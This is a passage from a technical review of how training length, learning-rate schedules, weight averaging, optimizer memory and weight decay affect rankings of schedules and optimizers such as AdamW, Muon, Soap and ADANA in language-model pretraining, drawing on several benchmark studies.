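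Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, extended the measurement to much longer runs. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model with a separately tuned cosine run for each doubling of length from 1x to 32x, and they call the final losses of these runs the cosine envelope. At intermediate checkpoints, the long runs had losses well above the envelope, as did those of a 300-million-parameter model trained for up to 16x. This is because, by the cosine formula, a 32x run is still at 99.8% of its peak learning rate when it passes 1x, so at that point it is practically a constant-rate run without a cooldown. Comparing a new method's finished short run with an early checkpoint of a longer baseline therefore makes the new method look better than it is.

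Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, give evidence that an unfinished schedule raises some candidates' losses more than others', which can change their ranking. They trained each of their image-classifier designs with a 200-epoch cosine schedule and again with a 12-epoch one. They calculated how well validation accuracy at various points correlated with the final accuracy of the 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. The learning rates in the table follow from the cosine formula.

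| Epochs completed | Planned epochs | Learning rate, share of peak | Correlation with final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 12 | 12 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 12 | 200 | 99% | 0.75 |
| 24 | 200 | 96% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 150 | 200 | 15% | 0.90 |
| 175 | 200 | 4% | 0.98 |

Twelve epochs take the same compute under either schedule, but the correlation with the final results was 0.91 for a completed 12-epoch schedule and 0.75 for the long schedule stopped at epoch 12. After 150 epochs, with more than 12 times the compute, the long schedule still predicted the final results slightly less well than the completed 12-epoch run. Its correlation barely changed between epochs 24 and 100, then rose steeply as the learning rate fell. Part of that rise is expected, because a late checkpoint comes from the same kind of run as the final result and is close to it, an advantage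 the completed 12-epoch runs did not have.

Dong and Yang do not say which type of correlation coefficient they report, so it cannot be converted into a reversal rate. If it is linear, a minority of very poor designs could raise all the figures. Comparing the two schedules is still informative because both were tested on the same designs. The comparison also supports the earlier suspicion that unfinished schedules caused some of the reversals that Wang and colleagues found in the same collection.

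Stopping early did no such harm in *DataDecide*, where the candidates differed only in their training text. The NAS-Bench-201 candidates differed in their operations and connections, which can change how much a high learning rate harms a network. Giving all candidates the same schedule therefore does not always make their unfinished runs comparable.

### Cooldowns and weight averaging

Hägele and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model with a cosine schedule and with a constant rate followed by a cooldown (often called warmup-stable-decay), tuning the peak rate for each. A cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the tuned cosine schedule at several training lengths. The two schedules also performed almost equally at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, with average benchmark scores of 46.20 for a linear cooldown and 46.26 for cosine. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown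 of only 10,000 steps nearly matched cosine.

The best peak learning rate for the cooldown schedule was about half that for cosine. A comparison that used the same peak rate for both could therefore favour either schedule, depending on the rate chosen.

Hägele and colleagues also measured the loss at points on a straight line between the model parameters from before and after the cooldown. The loss fell smoothly along the line, with no barrier. This is consistent with the parameters already jittering around the floor of a valley before the cooldown and then settling into it.

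Researchers can estimate how low a run's loss would be without the jitter from a high learning rate by averaging the parameters over recent steps, while training continues at the full rate. The jitter points in different directions at different times, so much of it cancels in the average. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the parameters of a constant-rate run within fixed windows of steps, the loss improved greatly but did not reach the level after a cooldown. When they averaged parameters during a long cosine run, the averaged intermediate models had nearly the same losses as shorter cosine runs that had finished. Saving such averages would make many half-finished runs usable for comparisons.

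Meterez and colleagues nearly closed the remaining gap with an average that covers more steps as the run gets longer. The weight of a past step in their average halves over about 4% of the steps taken so far. They chose the settings of a constant-rate run by its averaged loss at 4x and left them unchanged. With 150 million parameters, the averaged model stayed within 0.0051 of the cosine envelope up to 32x. With 300 million, it beat the envelope at every tested length from 4x to 16x. These runs used AdamW without weight decay, so the result may not hold for more common recipes.

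The batch size again affected which schedule performed best. Meterez and colleagues normally used batches of 256 sequences for the smaller model. With batches of 4,096, a constant rate with averaging generally beat cosine at every length beyond 1x, and it also beat a schedule in which the rate falls with the square root of the number of steps. The noisy quadratic predicts a change in this direction because larger batches contain less noise, so there is less reason to lower the rate. A comparison run with small batches may therefore favor the wrong schedule for a project that will use large ones.

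### An explanation from convex optimization

The noisy quadratic explains the drop in loss through random errors in the gradient. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the drop, but uses a known upper limit on the final error of stochastic gradient descent for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. When this limit is calculated at every step for cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, the resulting curves closely resemble the loss curves of real language models, including the sudden drop during the cooldown.

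For a constant learning rate, tuned for a run of T steps, the limit is

(D · G / √T) · √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1))

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G is an upper limit on the typical size of the gradient. The sum under the root grows with the logarithm of T, but a cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes this growth. At 100,000 steps, the factor that multiplies D · G / √T is about 3.6 for a constant rate and 2.7 with a cooldown over the last 20% of the run.

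The drop was clearly visible in these calculations only when the gradients did not shrink to zero during training. They might not shrink to zero because of random error, or because the loss surface has sharp creases. The gradient keeps its size right up to a crease, and steps of a fixed length jump back and forth across it. Schaipp and colleagues saw the same drop when they ran gradient descent on a creased surface with two variables. A cooldown may therefore help even when the gradient estimates are quite accurate.

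It is unclear why a theory of convex losses describes neural networks so well, since their loss surfaces are not convex. The theory also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent, while most of the curves it matches come from AdamW. It can explain differences between schedules but not between optimizers.

### The best learning rate for a longer run

Finishing every schedule removes one source of false rankings, but the best peak rate still changes with the horizon. In the worked example, a longer run eventually covers the flat direction even at a moderate rate, so the reward for haste shrinks and the cost of the noise remains. Schaipp and colleagues express the same trade-off as a limit on the final error with two parts:

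A / γ + B · γ

Here γ is the peak rate. The A term is large when the rate is too low for the parameters to travel far enough, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. The B term grows with the rate and depends on the gradients and the shape of the schedule. The sum is lowest at γ = √(A/B). For a schedule of fixed shape, this best rate is proportional to 1/√T.

The formula also shows how much reusing an old learning rate raises the limit. If a run is k times as long as the one used for tuning, the old rate is √k times too high, and the limit is (√k + 1/√k)/2 times its lowest value. That is 6% higher when the run doubles in length, 25% when it quadruples and 59% when it is eight times as long. These percentages apply to the distance from the lowest possible loss, not the whole loss, so the visible difference is smaller.

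Schaipp and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 124 and 210 million parameters. The best learning rate for 50,000 steps was about 0.001. They extended the runs to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Some runs kept the same rate, and others lowered it after 40,000 steps to 0.525 or 0.375 times its value, as the theory recommended. Lowering the rate reduced the final loss by about 0.01. They estimate that the runs with the original rate would have needed 6% to 7% more training to reach the same loss.

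Meterez and colleagues also found that the best learning rate was lower at longer horizons. For constant-rate runs with averaging, the best of three candidate rates in the smaller model was 0.003 up to 4x and 0.001 from 8x to 32x. In the larger model, the change came between 2x and 4x. A 1/√T rule predicts that the best rate falls by a factor of 5.7 from 1x to 32x, but the candidates were about a factor of three apart, which is too coarse to confirm or reject the rule. Meterez and colleagues say that earlier work, including a study of token horizons by Björck and colleagues, found roughly this rule in practice.

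In these results, the ranking of learning rates reversed, with 0.003 winning at 4x and losing at 32x. How much this matters in practice depends on what the run is compared with. The 150-million-parameter run with the settings chosen at 4x still ended close to a well-tuned cosine run. But when Meterez and colleagues retuned the settings at each length, the constant rate with averaging did substantially better than cosine on long runs.

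Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were more satisfied with settings carried over from short runs. They tuned optimizers for a 124-million-parameter model at 2.1 billion tokens and kept the settings for other run lengths, an approach they judged simple but effective. They still retuned at 16.8 billion tokens to get their best results. The changes they emphasize affect how long past gradients influence the optimizers' updates. For AdamW, for example, averaging squared gradients over many more steps than usual worked better.

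They then reused the new settings at 33.6 billion tokens, and the optimizers kept the same order. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the best learning rate falls as runs get longer. Under the 1/√T rule, the best rate falls by only 29% when a run doubles in length, and ignoring that is predicted to do little harm. Reused rates can also be somewhat too high for every optimizer without changing their order.

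### Linear and cosine decay

Even the better of two complete schedules can depend on the length of training. Everett and Qiu compared linear and cosine decay to zero after the same warmup. With all four optimizers they tested (AdamW, ADANA, Muon and Soap), linear decay gave the lower loss at 1x and cosine decay gave the lower loss at 8x and 32x. They trained only once per setting, with the same random seed and data order throughout. The agreement among the optimizers makes a chance result less likely, but the four comparisons are not independent repetitions.

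Both schedules average half the peak rate, but cosine stays higher during the first half of the decay and lower during the second. Three quarters of the way through, the rate is 25% of the peak under linear decay and 15% under cosine; nine tenths of the way through, it is 10% under linear and about 2% under cosine. Cosine thus spends more steps at high rates, which favour progress along flat directions, and more at very low rates, which reduce the noise. It is unclear why this would help only in longer runs. In Everett and Qiu's setup the schedule also scales the weight decay, so switching from linear to cosine changes how strongly the parameters shrink at each stage of training, which could contribute to the reversal.

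Convex theory does not predict this change of order. In calculations by Schaipp and colleagues, linear decay over the whole run is the best choice when the peak rate is properly tuned, and it matches the best possible guarantee for this class of problems. Their 50,000-step experiment agrees with the theory. The 124-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.9535 with linear decay over almost the entire run and 2.9660 with a cooldown over the last 20%, each at its own best peak rate. However, they did not compare linear decay with cosine in that experiment, and 50,000 steps amounted to only about 2x.

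Tuning matters to this result because the best peak rate for linear decay was about twice the best rate for the 20% cooldown, as the theory had predicted. At a fixed peak rate, a shorter cooldown can reach a lower loss. A researcher who tunes the rate for only one of two schedules may therefore see a difference that retuning for the other would reverse.

The ranking of two schedules can also depend on whether they are compared by loss or by benchmark score. Hägele and colleagues found that a cosine schedule gave a lower loss when the learning rate fell to zero than when it stopped at 10% of the peak. Yet their 1-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower average benchmark score when the rate fell to zero (45.88 versus 46.26). That difference could be noise. They suggest setting the peak and final rates separately.

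## Optimizer comparisons at different training lengths

An early dispute over misleading short runs concerned Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar optimizers, which give each parameter its own step size, often improved faster at first but finished with worse test results than SGD. Choi and colleagues replied in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that incomplete tuning explained much of the difference. When the constant ε in Adam's update is very large, the step sizes are nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam becomes SGD with momentum. Thoroughly tuned Adam should therefore do at least as well as SGD, and in their experiments it did. Studies of newer optimizers for language models also have to determine whether a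 difference comes from the optimizers themselves or from incomplete tuning.

### What each optimizer stores

All the optimizers in these studies keep running averages of past gradients. They differ in what they average, how many steps they average over, and how they use the result to rescale the update.

| Optimizer | What it stores | How it rescales the update |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Running averages of gradients and squared gradients | Divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients |
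| Muon | A running average of gradients | Gives all directions of a weight matrix about the same strength |
| Soap | AdamW's two averages, plus a record of how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together | Rotates the gradient to new axes, rescales it there as AdamW does, and rotates it back |
| AdEMAMix | AdamW's two averages, plus a much slower average of gradients | As AdamW does |
| ADANA | AdamW's two averages, over a window that grows during the run | As AdamW does, with a growing weight on the average gradient |

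Muon's rescaling is the least familiar. A weight matrix's update is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, an ordinary update mostly follows those few. Muon first shrinks the update so that no strength exceeds 1. It then applies a matrix formula five times, which changes each strength s as follows:

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

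Muon rescales directions with starting strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 so that all end up at about 0.7, and weak directions count as much as strong ones. It does this only for the matrices inside the network and uses AdamW for the vocabulary parameters.

ADANA averages over a window of about one eighth of the steps taken so far, or roughly 126 steps at step 1,000 and about 12,500 at step 100,000. AdamW's window stays the same length throughout.

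The optimizers Scion and Kron resemble Muon and Soap. Scion uses Muon's rescaling inside the network, but for the vocabulary parameters it uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. Kron, like Soap, builds its rescaling matrices from past gradients.

### Rankings after retuning at each length

Wen and colleagues designed their benchmark to rule out poor tuning as an explanation. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They tuned every setting this way for the 130-million-parameter model at 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x, and for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at 1x. For the larger models at 2x to 8x, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between earlier experiments.

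Such thorough searches are rare, and skipping them can change the result. Many earlier papers compared new optimizers with AdamW at a learning rate taken from GPT-3. On a 100-million-parameter model, tuning that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for several new optimizers. On the 520-million-parameter model at 8x, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW.

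The table gives Muon's lead over Soap and Kron, calculated from the published final losses. A negative number means that Muon was behind.

| Parameters | Compared with | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | Soap | 0.023 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| 130 million | Kron | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.011 | −0.001 |
| 300 million | Soap | – | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| 300 million | Kron | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
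| 520 million | Soap | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| 520 million | Kron | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The missing entry is for Soap, whose listed loss of 5.437 looks like a failed run. Muon clearly loses its early lead, but it is much less clear that Soap and Kron are ahead at 8x. Their margin is never more than 0.002, and the tuning procedure ignored improvements of up to 0.003.

Runs at 16x give better evidence that Soap overtakes Muon. Wen and colleagues trained two models for that long, with 130 and 300 million parameters, and Soap finished ahead of Muon on both. NAdamW, a version of AdamW that gives extra weight to the newest gradient, also beat Muon on the smaller model. It had been 0.067 behind Muon at 1x, a large gap by the standards of these experiments. However, the settings at 16x came from a formula fitted to the shorter runs, and that formula may have suited some optimizers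 better than others.

### Counting the reversals

Wen and colleagues list final losses for ten optimizers at each model size, so readers can compare the rankings at 1x and 8x training length. Each comparison keeps model size fixed and changes only the length of training and the settings tuned for it. The counts below treat ties as unreversed and leave out Soap at 300 million parameters.

| Parameters | Pairs | Reversed | Reversed, with gaps above 0.003 at both lengths |
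|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 45 | 12 | 7 |
| 300 million | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| 520 million | 45 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 126 | 21 (17%) | 9 (7%) |

All 21 reversals were between optimizers of the same kind. Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion rescale whole matrices, while the other six rescale each parameter separately. None of the 66 pairs with one optimizer from each group reversed between 1x and 8x, although one ended in a tie. A run at 1x was therefore enough to show that the matrix methods would do better at 8x, but not to rank them against each other, since 8 of the 15 pairs within that group reversed. The best optimizers changed places more often than the rest, as did the best image-classifier designs that Wang and colleagues studied.

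The most consistent reversal, which the paper does not emphasize, was between Scion and Kron. Scion was ahead at 1x and behind at 8x for all three model sizes, with a gap of at least 0.004 each time. AdamW had the largest fall. On the smallest model, it ranked first at 1x among the six methods that rescale parameters separately, but four of the others had passed it by 8x. At the two larger sizes, most of those four were already ahead of AdamW at 1x.

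Wen and colleagues suspect that Soap and Kron gain in long runs because they keep a record of how large past gradients were in different directions, which Muon and Scion don't do for the matrices inside the network. The losses fit this idea, since the gap moved in favour of Soap or Kron between 1x and 8x in every pairing with Muon or Scion, at every size. But these optimizers differ in other ways too, and nobody has tested the idea by adding or removing only the record.

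### Larger models

At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon and Soap over AdamW had fallen to about 1.1 times in tokens, and NAdamW did about as well as both. On ten benchmarks at 8x, AdamW had the highest average score, 67.15%, compared with 66.98% for Muon and 66.70% for NAdamW, though differences this small could be noise.

The settings for these runs again came from the fitted formula. Wen and colleagues checked the formula with a full search for AdamW at 1x, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they did not run an equivalent check for Muon or Soap. Everett and Qiu cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which Muon and Soap kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size. Some of the decline may come from settings that suited the larger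 model less well.

### Rankings with settings from shorter runs

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. For longer runs, they mostly reused the settings they had chosen at about 1x. They trained their largest models, which had 720 million parameters, for 8,000, 16,000 or 48,000 steps of about a million tokens each (roughly 0.6x, 1.1x and 3.4x).

Soap was ahead of AdamW at 1x and below, but AdamW passed it in the longest run. Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss along each parameter, was ahead of AdamW at 8,000 steps and then fell well behind. The long runs reused settings chosen for runs about a third as long, so AdamW may have come out ahead only because its settings carried over better.

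Whether an early lead lasts can depend on batch size. Semenov and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with batches of 131,000 tokens, and nearly every optimizer beat AdamW after 1 or 2 billion tokens, including Mars, Prodigy (which sets its own learning rate), and Lion and Signum (which use only the sign of the averaged gradient). After 16.8 billion tokens, these four were clearly behind AdamW. When the researchers doubled the batch size and kept the number of tokens the same, all four did at least about as well as AdamW. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, which helps methods that rely on signs, because noise can easily flip the sign of a small gradient. But doubling the batch size also halved the number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether the lower noise or the fewer steps mattered.

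AdEMAMix did best overall. On the 124-million-parameter model with small batches, a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all parameters led in the shortest runs, but AdEMAMix took the lead as training continued. On the 720-million-parameter model, AdEMAMix and Mars beat the other optimizers by a wide margin.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two studies disagree about how some of the same optimizer pairs compare as training gets longer. Semenov and colleagues found that Soap lost its lead over AdamW in longer runs. Wen and colleagues found Soap ahead at every length they could compare, with an advantage, measured in tokens, that grew as runs lengthened. They also found the opposite pattern for Sophia, which trailed AdamW in small experiments and slightly beat it with more data or a larger model. They found Muon clearly better than Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the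 reverse on their largest model. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. They argue that Mars and AdEMAMix have an advantage with small batches because they are designed to reduce noise, and that this advantage disappears with large batches.

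This explanation does not fit the results for Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with small batches and improved as batch size increased. It came second on their 720-million-parameter model, where each batch held about a million tokens. Noise may still explain part of AdEMAMix's success with small batches.

Learning rates are a more convincing explanation for the larger models. Wen and colleagues searched more widely at 520 million parameters and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million, carrying the values over from smaller models and not searching again for some optimizers. Their experiments suggest that these lower rates could have hurt the matrix methods. When they tried five learning rates on the 124-million-parameter model at 16.8 billion tokens, Soap and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest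 value tested, so the optimum could be higher. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon separate learning rates for its matrices and its vocabulary parameters, which improved its results.

Other settings can change which optimizer wins, even at the same training length. With a 583-million-parameter model at about 1x, Semenov and colleagues compared Soap and AdamW under conditions close to those of the original Soap paper. When they then raised the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW beat Soap. So they have shown that AdamW overtakes Soap in long runs only for a particular recipe. Testing whether this holds more generally would require a new learning-rate search for both optimizers at 3.4x.

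### Training up to 256x

Everett and Qiu compared AdamW, Muon, SOAP and ADANA on smaller models and over much longer runs, up to 256x at 51 million parameters, 32x at 124 million and 8x at 253 million.

Muon and Soap were ahead in most short and medium-length runs, with Muon usually first. ADANA started slightly behind AdamW and well behind Muon and Soap, but gained on all three as the runs got longer. On the 51-million-parameter model, ADANA had the lowest loss at 128x and Soap had the lowest at 256x. Soap was also first on the 124-million-parameter model at 32x. Because these were single runs, noise could easily explain the change in first place between 128x and 256x. ADANA's steady gains are harder to attribute to noise because they appeared at all three model sizes.

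This kind of progress can be hard to see in loss differences, because all the curves flatten as training continues. Everett and Qiu therefore also report a token multiplier, which is how many times as many tokens a baseline needs to reach the same loss. With AdamW as the baseline, Muon's multiplier stayed between about 1.4 and 1.7 at most lengths. Soap's was between 1.3 and 1.7 except at 128x, where it rose to about 1.9.

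ADANA's multiplier grew throughout. In its strongest version, the number of tokens AdamW needed to match it rose roughly as

AdamW tokens ∝ (ADANA tokens)^1.15 to (ADANA tokens)^1.20

Making the run ten times as long therefore raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. A theory of a related optimizer on a simplified problem predicts an exponent of 1.15. But at 2x, Muon needed only about 60% as many tokens as this version of ADANA to reach the same loss.

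The strongest version adds a weight-decay schedule designed for growing memory and limits the window near the end of training. Without these two changes, the exponents were 1.15, 1.06 and 1.03, from the smallest model to the largest. At 1.03, a run ten times as long raises the multiplier by only 7%. The standard version may gain less on larger models, but those models also trained over a narrower range of lengths, which makes the effect of model size hard to isolate.

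All these runs used batches of 256 sequences, or about 524,000 tokens. In a separate test at 8x with the number of tokens held constant, ADANA's loss began to rise once batches exceeded 32 sequences, while AdamW's barely changed up to about 256. The training length at which ADANA overtakes another optimizer probably depends on the batch size and could be shorter with smaller batches.

### Longer memory for longer runs

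For an optimizer with a fixed memory, a single number β sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. In Muon, for example, the average m changes at each step as follows:

new m = β · m + (1 − β) · gradient

A gradient from a steps ago has the weight β^a relative to the newest one. The memory window is

M = 1 / (1 − β)

At β = 0.98, M is 50 steps, and a gradient loses half its weight in the average after about 34 steps. AdamW and Soap average squared gradients in the same way.

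Everett and Qiu searched for the best window and learning rate together at each length, using the 51-million-parameter model. Between 1x and 128x, the best window rose from 20 steps to 1,280 for AdamW, from 20 to 640 for Muon and from 40 to 1,280 for Soap. The increase was not perfectly steady, and neighbouring windows often did almost equally well. For AdamW, the best window was about 1% of the run at 1x and 0.5% at 128x, so it grew nearly in proportion to training length.

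Semenov and colleagues' preference for a longer average of squared gradients in AdamW fits this pattern. In a run of 128,000 steps, they preferred a window of 1,000 steps, or about 0.8% of the run, to the usual 20 steps.

One reason for this pattern is that a longer average can detect weaker signals. Suppose that one direction has a small but persistent gradient and that each batch adds independent noise. The average keeps the persistent part and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to

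√((1 − β) / (1 + β))

of its original value. With a window of 20 steps, 16% of the noise remains. With 1,280, only 2% does. A gradient one twentieth as large as the noise is hard to see with the short window and stands out clearly with the long one. Everett and Qiu suggest that such weak, persistent gradients matter more late in training, after the network has learned the easier patterns.

A longer averaging window also makes the average respond more slowly when the gradients change, and it lets one unusually large gradient affect many later steps. The best learning rate therefore tended to fall as the window grew. In a short run, the slower response outweighs the benefit of less noise. Wen and colleagues give an extreme example at 1x on their smallest model, where raising β for AdamW's average gradient from 0.9 to 0.98 increased the loss from 3.529 to 3.882.

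This explanation applies directly to Muon, which averages the gradients themselves. But for AdamW and Soap, Everett and Qiu varied only the window for squared gradients. A longer window gives a steadier estimate of how large the gradients usually are, which may also help in long runs, but it does not separate a weak gradient from noise.

ADANA varies its momentum window during the run, but the window is longest just as the learning rate falls to zero. The strongest version uses a limit, which Everett and Qiu call momentum cooldown, to shorten the window again. The window cannot exceed the current learning rate divided by the amount the rate falls in one step. With a cosine schedule, this limit starts to shorten ADANA's window about four fifths of the way through the run, and near the end it allows a window of roughly half the remaining steps. Momentum cooldown substantially improved ADANA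 in long runs but made little consistent difference to AdamW, whose window was already short.

### Which reversals survive retuning

The reversal between AdEMAMix and Soap disappeared when Semenov and colleagues raised β for AdEMAMix's slow average from 0.999 to 0.9999, which restored AdEMAMix's lead. The change lengthened the averaging window from 1,000 steps to 10,000. A run of 33.6 billion tokens took 256,000 steps, so the old window covered 0.4% of it. AdEMAMix depends on long memory more than most optimizers do, so settings from a short run removed much of its advantage.

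ADANA's gain on AdamW passed a similar test. Choosing the best squared-gradient window and learning rate improved AdamW's loss by 0.0033 at 128x, but ADANA still gained on it as the runs got longer. This was despite ADANA keeping the same memory settings at every length while AdamW got new ones. However, AdamW's window for the gradients themselves stayed at 10 steps, so it never had the long gradient memory that distinguishes ADANA. The result rules out a poorly chosen squared-gradient window as the explanation, but it does not show that a growing window is better than a long fixed one.

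Retuning could weaken the other two reversals in these experiments. In the main comparison, both Muon and Soap had windows of 50 steps. Choosing the best window at 128x lowered Muon's loss by 0.0036 and Soap's by 0.0013, a net shift of 0.0023 in Muon's favour. Since Wen and colleagues measured gaps of at most 0.002 between them at 8x, a shift of this size could change which one is ahead. Retuning could also change whether ADANA leads Muon at 128x.

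The table lists the main reversals from the three studies. For Wen and colleagues' reversals up to 8x, it includes only pairs with gaps above 0.003 at both lengths.

| Study | Ahead in short runs | Ahead in long runs | Parameters | Lengths compared | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Scion | Kron | 130, 300 and 520 million | 1x and 8x | Retuned at each length |
| Wen and colleagues | Scion | Soap | 130 million | 1x and 8x | Retuned at each length |
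| Wen and colleagues | AdamW | Mars, Lion and Cautious (another AdamW variant) | 130 million | 1x and 8x | Retuned at each length |
| Wen and colleagues | Muon | Soap | 130 and 300 million | 2x and 16x | Settings at 16x from a formula |
| Wen and colleagues | Muon | NAdamW | 130 million | 1x and 16x | Settings at 16x from a formula |
| Semenov and colleagues | Soap | AdamW | 720 million | 1.1x and 3.4x | Settings reused from about 1x |
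| Semenov and colleagues | Sophia | AdamW | 720 million | 0.6x and longer | Settings reused from about 1x |
| Semenov and colleagues | AdEMAMix | Soap | 124 million | About 1x and much longer | Disappears after retuning |
| Everett and Qiu | Muon | Soap | 51 and 124 million | Short runs and the longest (256x and 32x) | Learning rate retuned, memory fixed |
| Everett and Qiu | Muon | ADANA | 51 million | Short runs and 128x | Learning rate retuned, memory fixed |
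| Everett and Qiu | AdamW | ADANA | 51 million | 1x and longer | Persists after AdamW's memory is retuned |

Poor tuning is least likely to explain the reversals at 130 million parameters between 1x and 8x, because Wen and colleagues searched every setting at both lengths. The Scion and Kron reversal is the best supported of these, since the same change appeared at two other model sizes. Two independent studies found that Soap overtakes Muon, but in both, the long runs used some settings that nobody had tuned for that length.

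### Results from AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark, measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a set level of performance on fixed hardware, rather than its loss after a fixed number of tokens. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 entries on nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Each entry had to use the same settings for every task, apart from the batch size. An entry that missed the target within the time limit got no credit for that task.

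Schedule-Free AdamW ranked first. It averages its parameters during training, so it doesn't need a decaying learning rate. An AdEMAMix entry ranked second, but it introduced its slow average so gradually, over 500,000 steps, that it was effectively AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the slow average, ranked lower. By contrast, AdEMAMix performed well in language-model training, where Semenov and colleagues could match its memory to the length of the run.

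Muon's best entry ranked sixth, but it rose to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier. Easier targets take less training to reach, so this resembles Muon winning a short comparison and losing a longer one. The result is also consistent with Muon's early lead in the language-model studies.

The resemblance is loose, partly because easing targets by the same percentage shortens some tasks far more than others. Making the targets 10% easier cut the NAdamW baseline's time to about 5% of the original on predicting ad clicks, but only to about 75% on language modelling. Muon may also have narrowly missed some of the original targets because it had to use the same settings on all nine tasks. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix method on which Soap builds, won an earlier AlgoPerf competition that let entrants try several settings per task, while Schedule-Free AdamW won the contest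 that allowed no tuning.

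## Weight decay, other regularizers and repeated data

The best weight decay strength (λ) depends on the length of training and on whether the extra tokens are new or repeated. If a longer run uses new text, the best λ falls, at least when the learning rate stays the same. If it repeats the same text, the model can start to memorize it, and the best λ may be far above the usual 0.1. A λ copied from a short run can therefore make a method look worse than it is. This happened in one much-discussed reversal, in which a newer kind of language model overtook the standard kind after many passes over the same data.

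### Weight decay as memory

At each step, AdamW multiplies every parameter by (1 − ηλ) and adds a new update. An update from a steps ago therefore survives with the weight

(1 − ηλ)^a ≈ e^(−aηλ)

After 1/(ηλ) steps, about 37% of it remains. Everett and Qiu, following a 2025 paper by Wang and Aitchison, treat this number of steps as the memory of the parameters. With u for the optimizer's update before the learning rate scales it, they rewrite the rule as a running average:

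new w = (1 − ηλ) · w + ηλ · (−u/λ)

The parameters are thus an average of past updates, and λ determines how far back the average goes. This average is separate from the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the memory is 2,000 steps for a λ of 0.5 and 10,000 steps for a λ of 0.1. In a run of 8,000 steps, the first covers a quarter of the run and the second is longer than the run. In a run of 128,000 steps, they cover 1.6% and 8%. Both lengthen when the learning rate falls, because a lower rate also makes weight decay shrink the weights less at each step.

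Weight decay shrinks the random starting parameters in the same way. After 8,000 steps of a cosine schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.001, they keep about 67% of their size if λ is 0.1 and 14% if it is 0.5. After 128,000 steps, almost nothing of them remains with either setting. Strong decay may help short runs partly because it removes random values that would disappear in a long run anyway. In a long run, the same decay discards updates that were still useful.

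### Strong decay in short runs

Semenov and colleagues compared weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 at a constant learning rate. Their models trained on each text only once, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results. AdamW did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than with 0.1 at every length up to 8.4 billion tokens, but worse at 16.8 billion. Most other optimizers followed the same pattern. Nearly all of them did much worse with no weight decay than with 0.1, and the gap grew as the runs got longer.

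Differences in weight decay can also be mistaken for differences between optimizers. Lion and Signum with a weight decay (λ) of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1 at every run length except the longest. A researcher who ran only the short tests might have credited Lion and Signum with a gain that AdamW also gets from stronger decay.

Giving every optimizer the same λ does not make the comparison fair either. Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 for Lion, 0.5 for Kron and 0.1 for AdamW. They also show two runs that differ in only one setting, such as weight decay, in which the run that improves faster at first levels off and the other overtakes it.

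### Two meanings of the coefficient

Semenov and colleagues found that longer runs need less weight decay. This seems to contradict the rule that the best weight decay grows with the square root of the Chinchilla multiple, but the two papers define the coefficient differently.

Semenov and colleagues report λ, which the optimizer multiplies by the learning rate at every step. Everett and Qiu report a coefficient c that they divide by S, the total number of steps. At the peak learning rate, each step removes the fraction c/S of every parameter, whatever that learning rate is. The two coefficients therefore match when

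λ = c / (η · S)

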